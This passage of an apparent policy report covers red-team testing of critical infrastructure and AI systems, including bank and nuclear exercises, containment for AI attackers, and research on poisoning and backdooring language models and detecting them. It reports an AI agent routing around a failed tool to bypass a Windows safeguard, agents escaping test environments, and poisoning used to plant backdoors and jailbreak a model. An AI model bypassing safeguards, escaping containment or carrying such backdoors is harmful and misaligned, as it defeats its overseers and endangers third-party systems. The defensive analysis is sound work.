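| Tabletop | Low: about ten person-days for the invented exercise, plus preparation | Easiest to share, since the scenario can use an invented service | Real decision-makers but imagined systems | Unclear authority, missing plans, people who can't reach each other |
| Wargame | Medium to very high | Higher, because the red team's best moves are useful to an enemy | An opponent who adapts, but outcomes that depend on rules and judgment | Plans that assume a passive or predictable enemy |
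| Expert site visit | Medium: a few scarce experts for several days | Highest, because the notes describe a real building | Real equipment but no real attack | Exposed equipment, parts that are hard to replace, careless habits |

The ministry would normally start with the tabletop exercise, because a morning's discussion may show that the more expensive wargame and site visit should examine something else. If the players can't agree who has the authority to stop the login service, the ministry can settle that without a wargame. If they agree on a plan to switch to a spare login service, a wargame can test whether the red team would attack the spare first. Experts can then visit the site to check where the spare is and who has the keys, but engineers have to switch it on to find out whether it starts within a day.

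## Running live tests on networks, buildings and staff

A live test can show things that a discussion or site visit does not, such as whether the night shift would notice an intruder. It is also riskier, because the red team acts against systems, buildings and people the country is depending on at the time. Two established schemes handle this risk differently. European authorities arrange for red teams to attack banks in secret for months, while the US nuclear regulator stages mock armed raids on power plants and tells the operators in advance.

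### Secret attacks on European banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) coordinates TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming). Banks can use it to meet their legal duty to undergo a realistic attack every three years. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the red team attacks the live systems behind a bank's most important functions. A country can extend the scheme to telecom companies and utilities, so it could presumably cover data centers too.

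Only a few of the bank's staff, called the control group, know about the test. A test manager from the authority follows their work and can refuse to recognize a test that breaks the rules. An outside intelligence team studies the bank and its likely attackers, and a red team, normally also from outside, carries out the attacks. Everyone else at the bank and its suppliers belongs to the blue team. Separating intelligence from attack helps because a red team that picked its own adversary might pick one it already knew how to imitate.

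| Stage | Time | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | Choose the control group, set the scope, assess the risks, hire the outside teams |
| Threat briefing | About 4–6 weeks | Study likely attackers and write the scenarios |
| Attack plan | About 2–3 weeks | Turn the scenarios into steps, deadlines and limits |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Try to reach the agreed targets |
| Debrief | Up to 10 weeks | Write both sides' reports, replay the attack, work together on alternatives |
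| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks | Agree what went wrong and who will fix it |

A test that uses all the time allowed, with 12 weeks of attacks, takes about 15 months, not counting the authority's review of the reports.

During preparation, the bank lists its critical functions, usually no more than ten, and explains why it left any out of the test. For each system in scope, the control group sets at least one "flag", a target the red team must reach to prove it got into the system. In the invented hospital referral service, a flag could be placing a harmless file on the login server.

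The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, which together must cover theft, tampering and shutdown. They normally imitate known attackers, but one may be a "scenario-X" that goes beyond anything the intelligence team has seen. This option helps find hidden weaknesses, because a test based only on past attacks would mostly find weaknesses that somebody has already exploited.

Twelve weeks is short compared with the time a state can spend on an attack, and the red team has to obey the law. The control group therefore plans in advance where it may need to give the red team access, which the ECB calls a "leg-up". This could be a user account, a connection to the internal network or information about a system. It should not be the flag itself, and the control group should not switch off a security control. The test manager has to approve each leg-up, and the red team has to list it in its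 report.

Suppose the red team in the hospital test spends four weeks trying to get into the contractor's network and fails. The control group then gives it an ordinary employee's account, and by week nine the team has placed its file on the login server. The ministry learns that the contractor's outer defenses kept this team out for four weeks but its inner defenses failed. Without the account, the test would have ended with a reassuring result and no information about the inner defenses.

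If an employee catches the red team, the control group looks for a way to continue without revealing the test. If there is none, it can suspend the scenario and, with the test manager's approval, let the attackers and defenders finish it together. The ECB's separate guidance on such joint work (ECB, 2025) reserves it for exceptional circumstances.

After the attack ends, the control group tells the blue team about the test. The red team submits its report within four weeks, and the blue team compares it with its own records. The two teams then replay the attack step by step and discuss what the red team could have done with more time. Afterward they examine alternative attacks together, a stage known as purple teaming, which the ECB made compulsory in the 2025 revision.

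The authority signs a statement that the bank followed the rules, rather than giving it a pass or fail grade. The statement also lists any functions in scope that the red team did not test. The scheme is a good model for procedure, but the framework includes no figures on how often these tests find serious weaknesses or whether the banks suffer fewer breaches afterward.

### Mock raids on US nuclear plants

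The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes results from its force-on-force exercises. It has run them since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Each nuclear plant had one about every eight years before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and has had one every three years since late 2004. Operators run their own exercises in between.

According to an NRC staff paper, inspectors first spend a week at the plant, where they tour the site, study its defense plan and hold tabletop drills. They use what they learn, along with advice from active-duty special forces, to design the attacks. The mock attackers rehearse for the next two weeks, during which the operator can object to anything it considers unrealistic or outside the official description of the threat. The inspectors then return for a second week to watch the attacks.

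The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or spent fuel. This resembles the search for the worst combination of losses in an attacker-defender model. The guards have to stop the attackers from disabling the whole set, so attackers who destroy one pump but can't reach its backup have not won.

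The weapons fire blanks, and laser equipment records the hits. Operators get advance notice, partly so they can bring in a second set of guards. One set takes part in the exercise while the other protects the plant against real attackers.

The NRC sorts the outcomes into four categories. An exercise is effective if the guards protect the target set and ineffective if the attackers destroy all of it. It is marginal if the attackers destroy only part of the set before the guards stop them. It is indeterminate if something distorted the exercise, such as a controller's mistake or guards who won by departing from their plan.

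| Year | Exercises | Effective | Marginal | Ineffective | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The figures come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 and its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025. They include one inspection each year at a nuclear fuel facility. The agency withholds the details so that real attackers can't use them. A government could publish counts like these for its data centers without naming a site or a weakness.

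Early results were much worse. Lyman (2026) recounts in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, or 47%, even though operators had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the regulator. Security has probably improved since then, but the attackers and the rules have also changed, so the old and new failure rates are not strictly comparable.

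NRC staff report that the exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans", even at plants that have been through several inspections. This is good evidence for live testing and some support for the claim that weaknesses can be hard to see, but it doesn't show that the hidden ones are the most damaging.

### Who should control the exercise?

The NRC is now handing the exercises over to the plants. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' April decision to keep one NRC-run exercise per inspection for the current three-year cycle and give operators a larger role in writing the scenarios. NRC staff had recommended two exercises. After this cycle, operators will run the exercises themselves and the agency will observe. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency will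 phase out its own exercises by 2028.

The agency's main arguments are experience and cost. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* estimates that the revised security inspections need about half the resources of the previous ones. Lyman answers that a plant that runs its own test has too many chances to rig the result. He quotes David Orrik, who led the early exercises and called a similar proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

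The existing scheme is not fully independent either. The industry's trade association manages one of the two teams of mock attackers, and two power companies manage the other. But the attackers must train to the agency's standards, and its inspectors oversee them. The agency also supplies the laser equipment and writes the scenarios. According to its staff, none of the three main protections against conflicts of interest applies when inspectors only observe an operator's exercise.

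Lyman's objection is persuasive. The commissioners promised to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but an exercise the operator controls is a poor way to detect a decline. A government that applies the scheme to data centers should let operators correct factual errors in a scenario but choose the attackers and targets itself.

### What a test against a top state would need

A bank test imitates attackers that an intelligence company can study, and a nuclear exercise imitates the attacker in the official threat description. Neither is designed to show how well an AI company would withstand an attack that a leading state has made its top priority (OC5). Gekker and colleagues want a specification for a test that would show this, setting out what the red team must have and what it may do.

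They report that companies can generally hire a red team that imitates a criminal gang (OC3) and some state attackers (OC4), though often at a high price. They argue that no commercial service fully simulates OC5, because those attackers are far more capable than a conventional red team. A red team of ten working for 12 weeks puts in about 2.3 person-years, while an OC5 operation may use 1,000 people for several years. A state may also have spent decades placing spies and collecting unknown software flaws. A security company can't replicate that preparation, and much of what a state does would be illegal for the company's staff.

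A red team can't reproduce all this, so the specification would give it some of the results. The main requirements would be:

- **Resources.** The specification states the person-years of expert work and the operating budget. Otherwise a company could hire a small team, restrict it heavily and still claim to have passed.
- **Expertise.** The team includes specialists in both conventional security and machine learning. They examine the servers that run the model, access to training data and checkpoints, and what an intruder could do with the company's own AI tools.
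- **Granted access.** The team receives an insider's credentials, knowledge of how the systems work, entry to the building and network access equivalent to exploiting an unknown flaw.
- **Methods.** The team may test physical security, try to deceive staff and run malicious code. It may also use human intelligence, real or simulated.
- **Secrecy.** The specification says when the security staff must not know about the test, so that it can measure whether they detect an attack.
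- **Incentives.** Testers earn more money or a better reputation for finding serious weaknesses, and successive exercises use different strategies.

Suppose the specification asks for 12 people for nine months, or nine person-years. At an invented $400,000 per person-year plus $1 million for operations, the test would cost $4.6 million. That is a lot for a security test but less than half of what an OC4 attacker may spend on one operation.

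A test that gives the red team an insider's account and the system's design can show how far the team gets, how long the defenders take to notice and whether they can remove the team. Those results are useful even if, as a company could object, anyone with that access is sure to get in. The test can't show how difficult it would be for a real state to recruit the insider, so the test report has to separate what the team achieved from what it was given.

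The specification is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that a team following it would behave like a real OC5 attacker. Gekker and colleagues also acknowledge that some companies may reject rigid requirements. A government could begin with the rules on resources and granted access, because a test without either is likely to reveal little.

### Choosing secrecy, setting and scope

Secrecy is the clearest difference between the two schemes. A bank's defenders must not know about the test, because it is partly meant to show whether they would notice an attack. Guards at a nuclear plant are told in advance, because a surprise raid could end with them shooting at people they believe are terrorists. An announced test misses ordinary carelessness, since staff who know the date will lock the doors. A data center can keep the network attack secret and warn only the guards' supervisors about any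 physical intrusion, but it should warn all the guards if they carry guns.

The team also has to decide whether to use the production system or a replica. Production systems contain forgotten accounts and hurried repairs that a replica usually lacks, but a test could disrupt service for real users. The ministry could let the red team get as far as the cooling controller in the live data center and then stop. Engineers could then test what harmful commands would do on a replica of the controller. The team should run attacks on a model's training on a replica from the start.

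**Scope** affects which weaknesses a test can find. TIBER-EU fixes the targets but lets the red team reach them through any part of the bank's computer network, which is a good rule for finding hidden dependencies. If the ministry put only the two data centers in scope, the team would never examine the login contractor. If it instead set the goal of stopping the referral service, the team could reach the contractor without being directed there. The control group therefore needs to get permission for the likely routes before the attack begins.

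Several organizations that rely on the same supplier can share a test. The ECB advises them to keep the number of participants small, put one control group in charge and use the same outside teams throughout. At least one scenario has to cover the supplier's systems. Shared testing could be the most useful part of the scheme for AI infrastructure. Three ministries that rent servers from one cloud company would otherwise run three tests, and each might assume that someone else was testing the company.

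Finally, the red team can work against the defenders or with them. Gekker and colleagues argue that joint work produces richer findings than either team working alone, because defenders can adapt to a technique as soon as they see it. But defenders who are shown an attack as it happens can't find out whether they would have noticed it themselves. The ECB solves this problem by having the red team attack independently first, then work with the defenders once that result is on record.

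### Rules of engagement and safeguards

The written rules should be specific enough for a tired person to apply at three in the morning. For the hospital test, they might include:

- The red team may reach the cooling controller but may not send it a command.
- The attack stops if the service handles fewer than 1,500 letters in an hour when it should be handling 2,000.
- Any member of the control group can stop the test by telephone, and one of them is always on duty.
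- The team may not contact employees' families or use their private accounts.
- A guard who catches a team member can call a number that the guard already has, rather than one that the team member provides.

**Halt rules** have to cover more than damage. Under TIBER-EU, the control group can pause or end the test at any time, including when it discovers a real intruder. If the red team finds a critical flaw, the control group can start repairing it during the test. Before the test begins, the bank checks that it can restore the systems from backups.

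Defenders who believe a test attack is real can also cause harm, for example by calling the police or disconnecting a service that patients need. The ECB therefore wants trusted members of the control group at the top of the chain that handles security incidents, so that they can stop such responses without revealing the test to everyone. A data center's control group may need a similar contact at the power company and the fire service.

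To be legally covered, a red team first needs the owner's consent, but the contract must also limit what the team can do. TIBER-EU contracts should prohibit the team from destroying equipment without authorization, intentionally interrupting critical functions, attacking systems outside the scope or disclosing results. They should also state how the parties are protected if something goes wrong. For a national exercise, lawyers may need to consult several ministries, as they did before Eligible Receiver 97.

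The same contracts should ban threats, blackmail and bribery of employees, even though a real state might use all three. The ban limits the human intelligence work that Gekker and colleagues have in mind, but a government can ask one volunteer at the contractor to play the recruited insider and share their access with the red team. This shows what a recruited employee could do without testing whether a real one would accept a bribe.

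Staff also need protection after the test. If the report names an employee who held a door open for a tester, people will learn to hide mistakes and may refuse to cooperate next time. The report should give the person's role only where it matters, and managers should agree before the test not to punish anyone for being deceived. When hundreds of people use a door, someone will eventually let a stranger in, so the fix should not depend on one employee being more suspicious.

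Controls on the **custody of findings** start before the test produces any results. TIBER-EU participants use a code name for the bank in documents and messages, and the bank has to control who can read, keep and destroy the reports. The authority can ask for versions without machine names or network addresses. A ministry that oversees 20 data centers should also ask for versions without these details, because a single file with the full results for all of them would be very valuable to an attacker.

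After the test, the red team also has to delete its tools, close its remote connections and help the owner change every password it obtained. Backups made during the test may contain the red team's software, and restoring one later would reinstall that software. The control group should label these backups and keep instructions for cleaning them.

### AI systems as attackers

Much of a red team's work is repetitive, and AI can now do part of it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research center, worked with Anthropic on ALOHA, a system that uses Anthropic's model Claude to reconstruct known cyberattacks so that defenders can test their defenses against them. According to SIGNAL Media, a person enters a written description of an attack, and a complex attack may have about 100 steps to reproduce.

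The researchers tried the system on a model of a water treatment plant that PNNL operates for the US cybersecurity agency. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that reconstructing the attack took three hours instead of several weeks. Defenders then run the attack against their protections, improve them where necessary and can run it again (PNNL, 2026).

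The speed is most valuable for repeated tests. If an expert needs two 40-hour weeks to reconstruct an attack, a three-hour method could reconstruct 26 in the same time. An operator could repeat an attack after every important software update instead of waiting three years for the next full test. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) adds that organizations without the money or staff for conventional tests could use such a tool.

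The time saving in this experiment is the developers' own estimate, and it comes from a model plant. The system reproduced an attack that people had already described, so the result doesn't show that it can find a hidden weakness. However, the researchers ran the experiment in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, and far more capable models are now available.

Real attackers use AI. Axios reports that Anthropic found evidence in late 2025 of Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude to break into about 30 organizations. A red team that works without AI may therefore be slower than the attackers it is supposed to imitate. AI can also partly make up for a commercial team having fewer people than a state.

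One episode in the water-plant test shows why an AI attacker needs stricter limits. The researchers had given Claude a tool for getting past a Windows security feature. When the tool failed, Claude found and used another known method. This behavior is useful in a red team, but it also means that a list of approved tools doesn't limit what the system will do. A written instruction to stay inside the test network may not be enough either.

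That concern is no longer theoretical, because AI agents got out of test environments in 2026. The joint AI red-team exercises that NSPM-11 allows between US agencies and companies should therefore have more containment than a test with human attackers:

- The AI system works on a replica by default, and the network itself blocks every route out. A person approves each action that would affect a live system.
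- Its passwords work only on the systems in scope and expire when the session ends.
- The control group can cut its power or network connection from equipment that the AI system cannot reach.
- A separate machine records everything it does, and the AI system has no permission to change those records.
- Before the test, human specialists try to break out of the environment themselves.
- The control group knows whom to warn outside the organization if the AI system gets out, because the next network it reaches will belong to someone who never agreed to a test.

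The test environment is difficult to isolate completely if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the environment needs a connection to them. The control group can restrict that connection to a single monitored channel, but details of the site's weaknesses will still reach the developer. For the most sensitive sites, the government should use a model that runs on its own isolated machines, even if that model is less capable.

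## Testing whether AI models could be secretly corrupted

A red team that reaches a model's weights or training data could alter the model without disrupting any servers or cooling pumps. Users would still get sensible answers except in the few cases the attacker had targeted. This makes a corrupted model the strongest candidate for a weakness that is very damaging but that a defender would not think to rank first.

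### Why sabotage shows and subversion may not

Model sabotage lowers a model's capability, which developers measure constantly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text, and compared how well each predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

loss of quality ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

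Here C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has been trained. The more text Halder and colleagues corrupted, the worse the model did. But a real developer has no otherwise identical model trained on uncorrupted text for comparison, so it could mistake mild sabotage for a disappointing training run.

Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of model subversion, in which an attacker makes a model serve the attacker's interests. Political bias is the easiest to find because an evaluator can ask about the same subject many times, though people will disagree about what counts as neutral. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would look for ways to help the attacker and hide this from its testers. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet do this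 but might soon be able to.

The invented hospital referral service shows why a backdoor can escape notice. Suppose the model normally misjudges 1% of the 40,000 letters it handles each day, and doctors check 400 of them at random. They would find about four errors a day. If sabotage raised the error rate to 5%, they would find about 20 a day and notice within a week.

Now suppose a backdoor marks 20 urgent letters a day from one town as routine. The overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.05%. In six weeks the doctors find about 168 ordinary errors and eight that the backdoor caused. Chance alone would typically move the ordinary count up or down by about 13, so the extra eight don't stand out. The doctors would have to sort the errors by town to see the pattern, which they would have no particular reason to do.

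There is little public evidence of real attacks. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get past the model's safety limits. One person did this without breaking into any computer system, which suggests that a state could do more, but it doesn't show that any state has.

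### What 250 documents did

Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. Then, in post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence pre-training, an attack known as data poisoning.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

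The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents in the training text, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

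Few states would put much effort into making a model produce gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without any post-training. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more harmful backdoors, such as ones that affect computer code. Souly and colleagues did get models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But they poisoned the data for a later training stage, which an outsider usually can't reach.

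They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives realistic post-training. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In a later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents with clean post-training. A trigger could still make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13%. With the other kind, the largest model did so on only about 10%. The poisoned and clean versions of the largest model averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on general ability tests,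 so these scores would not have revealed the tampering.

Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents, in a single run with the less effective kind of trigger. The resulting backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, a far weaker result than Souly and colleagues got with a tenth as many documents. More harmful behavior may therefore require much more poison. All of Hu and colleagues' models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the study can't establish whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters for this kind of backdoor. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the same number would be 100 million poisoned tokens, while the same share would be 100 billion.

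The evidence on model size also conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to corrupt. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after post-training. The model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. That study shifted a model's preference between named things and did not plant a hidden command, so both results could be right. Neither study establishes what would happen in a frontier model.

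### How good would a filter have to be?

Developers filter their training text, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poison an attacker would need to supply to get enough past a very good filter:

poison supplied = poison needed ÷ (1 − share the filter catches)

In this estimate, the 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If the filter catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker has to supply 287,000 ÷ 0.001, or about 287 million tokens, for that many to get through. The hypothetical model has 5 trillion parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in all, so the poison is 0.00029% of the text. If the filter catches 99%, about 29 million tokens would be enough.

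The first input is slightly wrong. Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per document, but Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680, which brings the total to 420,000 tokens. The attacker would then need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. This correction hardly affects the argument, and other assumptions matter more.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. The computing needed for training grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so the hypothetical model would need about 150,000 times as much as their largest one. Nobody has published a poisoning experiment near that scale.

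The filter is also more useful than the tiny percentage makes it look, because it forces the attacker to supply 250,000 documents instead of 250, without knowing which of them the developer will collect. A state could probably write that many but would have more trouble placing them where the developer looks. Anthropic considers access to those places a tighter limit on attackers than the number of documents.

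A filter's catch rate may also vary from attack to attack. One attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or miss them all. If it misses them, 250 documents get through, however high its average catch rate. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to remove the poison even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

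Finally, the calculation assumes that the filter never removes clean text, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. If it wrongly removed 1% of the 100 trillion tokens, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of good text to keep out 420 million bad ones. Most developers would loosen such a filter. The calculation still gives developers a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but it is a poor estimate of what an attack would cost.

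The attacker has to choose the poisoned data before the developer inspects the training data and the finished model, which gives defenders one advantage. A developer that keeps an exact record of its training text can search it again when better filters appear.

### What the TrojAI program found

A government that buys a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years on this problem in a program called TrojAI. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and tampered models so no team could tune its detector to the answers. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

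**Weight analysis** checks a model's weights for unusual statistical patterns without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and tampered models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

**Trigger inversion** works backwards from suspicious behavior to an input that could cause it. It was arguably the more successful method, especially on the larger models tested, but it takes much more computing power. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models because a language model can receive so many possible inputs.

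The detectors also raised false alarms, because clean models can learn faulty shortcuts that look like backdoors. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Suppose a government screens 200 models, two of which an attacker has altered. A detector that catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will flag about two altered models and ten clean ones. Investigators will then spend most of their time on clean models, although the faulty shortcuts they find may still be worth fixing.

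Some detectors did worse when backdoors were unreliable. The evaluators scored detectors on a scale where 1.0 means perfectly separating clean models from tampered ones and 0.5 means guessing. Four detectors scored 1.0 on the official language-model test, but on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, the worst score was close to 0.5. The weakness isn't universal, since the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05 in an earlier round with question-answering models. But an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If the backdoor in the referral service worked on only 30% of the intended letters, it would still delay about 250 urgent cases in six weeks.

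Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. They also list what the program did not cover, including models with more than 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and agents, all of which governments now rely on.

Newer tools have somewhat widened what testers can detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works because poisoned models tend to reveal fragments of the data that poisoned them. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms. The scanner works best on backdoors with one fixed response, and Microsoft warns against treating it as a complete solution. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that found phrases similar to a known backdoor's trigger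 without setting the backdoor off, which gives investigators a lead but not proof.

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files. A ministry that rents a model over the internet does not have these files, so its contract should require the developer to run agreed scans or let an independent tester run them.

### An exercise with two teams

No scan can certify that a large model is uncorrupted, so the government also needs to know how easily someone could corrupt one. Banerjee and Aarne propose a program for AI companies that would test this with two red teams. The first would try to break in. The second would start with access and try to corrupt a model on a replica of the training system.

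The second team begins with every advantage: full access, knowledge of the defenses and plenty of time. The control group then reduces these advantages round by round until the defenders can detect and block the attack. For the referral service, the attackers might try to make the model misjudge a set of invented letters. The exercise could go like this:

| Round | What the attackers have | Result |
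|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom to change any training data, knowledge of the filter and of the defenders' tests, eight weeks | The backdoor works and the defenders miss it |
| 2 | The same, but the defenders keep their tests secret | The backdoor works and the defenders miss it |
| 3 | The same as round 2, but without knowledge of the filter | The defenders find the backdoor after training |
| 4 | The same as round 3, but a second person must approve every change to the data | The defenders stop the change before training |

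The results show the developer roughly how much protection it needs, but not whether it needs all three measures, because each round kept the restrictions from the one before. The control group should run another round in which the attackers know the filter and the tests but still need a second person's approval. If the defenders win again, the approval rule may be enough on its own. It would also be more reliable than secrecy, since a state may have recruited somebody who knows how the filter works.

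The defenders know that an attack is under way, so they could win by declaring every model corrupt. To prevent this, the control group can give them eight models and toss a coin for each to decide whether the attackers may alter it. A defender who guessed would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. After the exercise, the control group should destroy the altered models so that nobody deploys one by mistake.

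The two teams' results are most useful together. Suppose the second team's attack requires changing training data over two weeks. The attack would fail if the first team could only read the data, or if the defenders removed that team after a day. If the first team could change files unnoticed for a month, the developer has a serious problem, even though neither team carried out the whole attack. The control group should therefore record whether the first team got in, what kind of access it gained, and how long it kept that access.

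### What a replica leaves out

The two-team exercise doesn't cover attackers who never break into the developer's systems, such as someone who poisons public web pages. Banerjee and Aarne say they are uncertain how to test for this kind of poisoning. The poisoned data has to get through collection, filtering, pre-training and post-training before it has any effect, so a realistic test would have to run the whole process at full scale, on a training run that the developer can't risk losing.

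A live test, in which the red team plants poisoned data on public web pages, could also corrupt the models of other developers who collect those pages and never agreed to take part.

Defenders can test some of the stages separately. For the filter, they can add harmless, marked documents to a private copy of the incoming text and count how many survive. With 10,000 documents, a filter that catches 99.9% should miss about ten and one that catches 99% should miss about 100, which is a large enough difference to distinguish them. The test measures only how well the filter catches the kinds of documents the testers thought of. For the later stages, researchers can poison small models and follow them through post-training, but applying the findings to a large model is risky because of the conflicting results on model size.

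The replica has the same problem of scale. A developer is unlikely to spend as much on a copy as on its main system, so the copy will probably train a smaller model on less data. It will also be less messy than a live system, and Banerjee and Aarne say they are not confident that test systems are realistic enough.

Some checks are safe to run on the real system. A tester with permission can ask to change a harmless file in the training data and see whether anyone demands a second approval. The developer can also compare the digital fingerprints of the model in service and the version it approved, which would reveal whether someone had swapped the model. But the fingerprints would still match if an attacker had corrupted the model before approval.

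The remaining protection is to limit what a corrupted model can do. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because a backdoor, whatever its trigger, can do harm only when the agent acts. A separate program can block dangerous commands or hold them until a person approves. The referral model only sorts letters and gives no commands, so the ministry would have to watch for patterns in its decisions. It could have a second model from a different developer sort the same letters, then send any disagreements to a doctor. It would first need to check that the two developers did not train on the same data.

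## Judging what an exercise has shown

In the exercise with eight models, the control group knows which ones the attackers altered, so it can mark the defenders' answers right or wrong. Most exercises have no answer key. If a red team fails to get into a data center, the control group cannot look up whether another way in exists. It has to judge how much it can conclude from the result, and it should choose its measures before the attack starts.

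### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what officials need to know. The results below come from an invented test of the hospital referral service's login system.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reached | Whether the team reached the agreed target | Yes: a harmless file on the login server |
| Time to detection | From the team's first action until a defender recognizes an attack | 12 days |
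| Time to effect | From the team's first action until it could cause the loss | 20 days |
| Time to recovery | From the loss until normal service, with no backlog | 3 days, in a separate rehearsal |
| Share of attack paths tried | Paths tried ÷ paths on the team's list | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Quality of decisions | Outsiders' score for the defenders' choices | 3 out of 5 |

The times are most useful together:

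margin = time to effect − time to detection − time to remove the attacker

If the contractor needs ten days to remove an intruder, the margin is 20 − 12 − 10 = −2 days. The defenders noticed the attack well before it could do harm but could not have removed the team in time. They need to save more than two days by noticing sooner or acting faster, whichever is cheaper.

An exercise that counts an alarm as detection can overrate a site's defenses, because people may not act on the alarm. In July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at Y-12, a complex in Tennessee where the US Department of Energy (DOE) stores weapons-grade uranium, and defaced the building that holds it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.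 One guard silenced a local alarm without looking outside, and others heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance. A test that measured only the time to the first alarm would have given Y-12 a very good score.

The share of paths tried depends on a list that somebody wrote, so a team that tries all 14 may still have missed others in the building. Decisions are harder to score because people tend to judge them by how they turned out. An operator who disconnects the login service because of strong evidence that later proves wrong may still have decided well. Two outsiders should therefore score each decision independently, using a log that ends at the moment of the decision.

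These figures are also a poor basis for ranking data centers, because scores aren't comparable between sites that faced different attacks by different teams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, warns against confusing red-teaming with benchmarking. A benchmark measures kinds of harm that people already understand, while a red team may find new ones.

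### Failed attacks and granted access

A successful attack proves that a way in exists, but a failed one proves much less. Suppose a red team makes ten independent attempts to enter the login contractor's network, and all ten fail. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. The highest p that would still produce ten failures at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

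If a red team makes ten attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. An adversary with that success rate would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. The red team would need 59 failures in a row to lower the upper limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Even this weak conclusion requires the attempts to be independent. If the team sent ten versions of one deceptive email and a single filter rule blocked them all, the ten emails count as one attempt, and the upper limit is 95%. The limit also applies only to attackers like this team, because a state with better tools has a different p.

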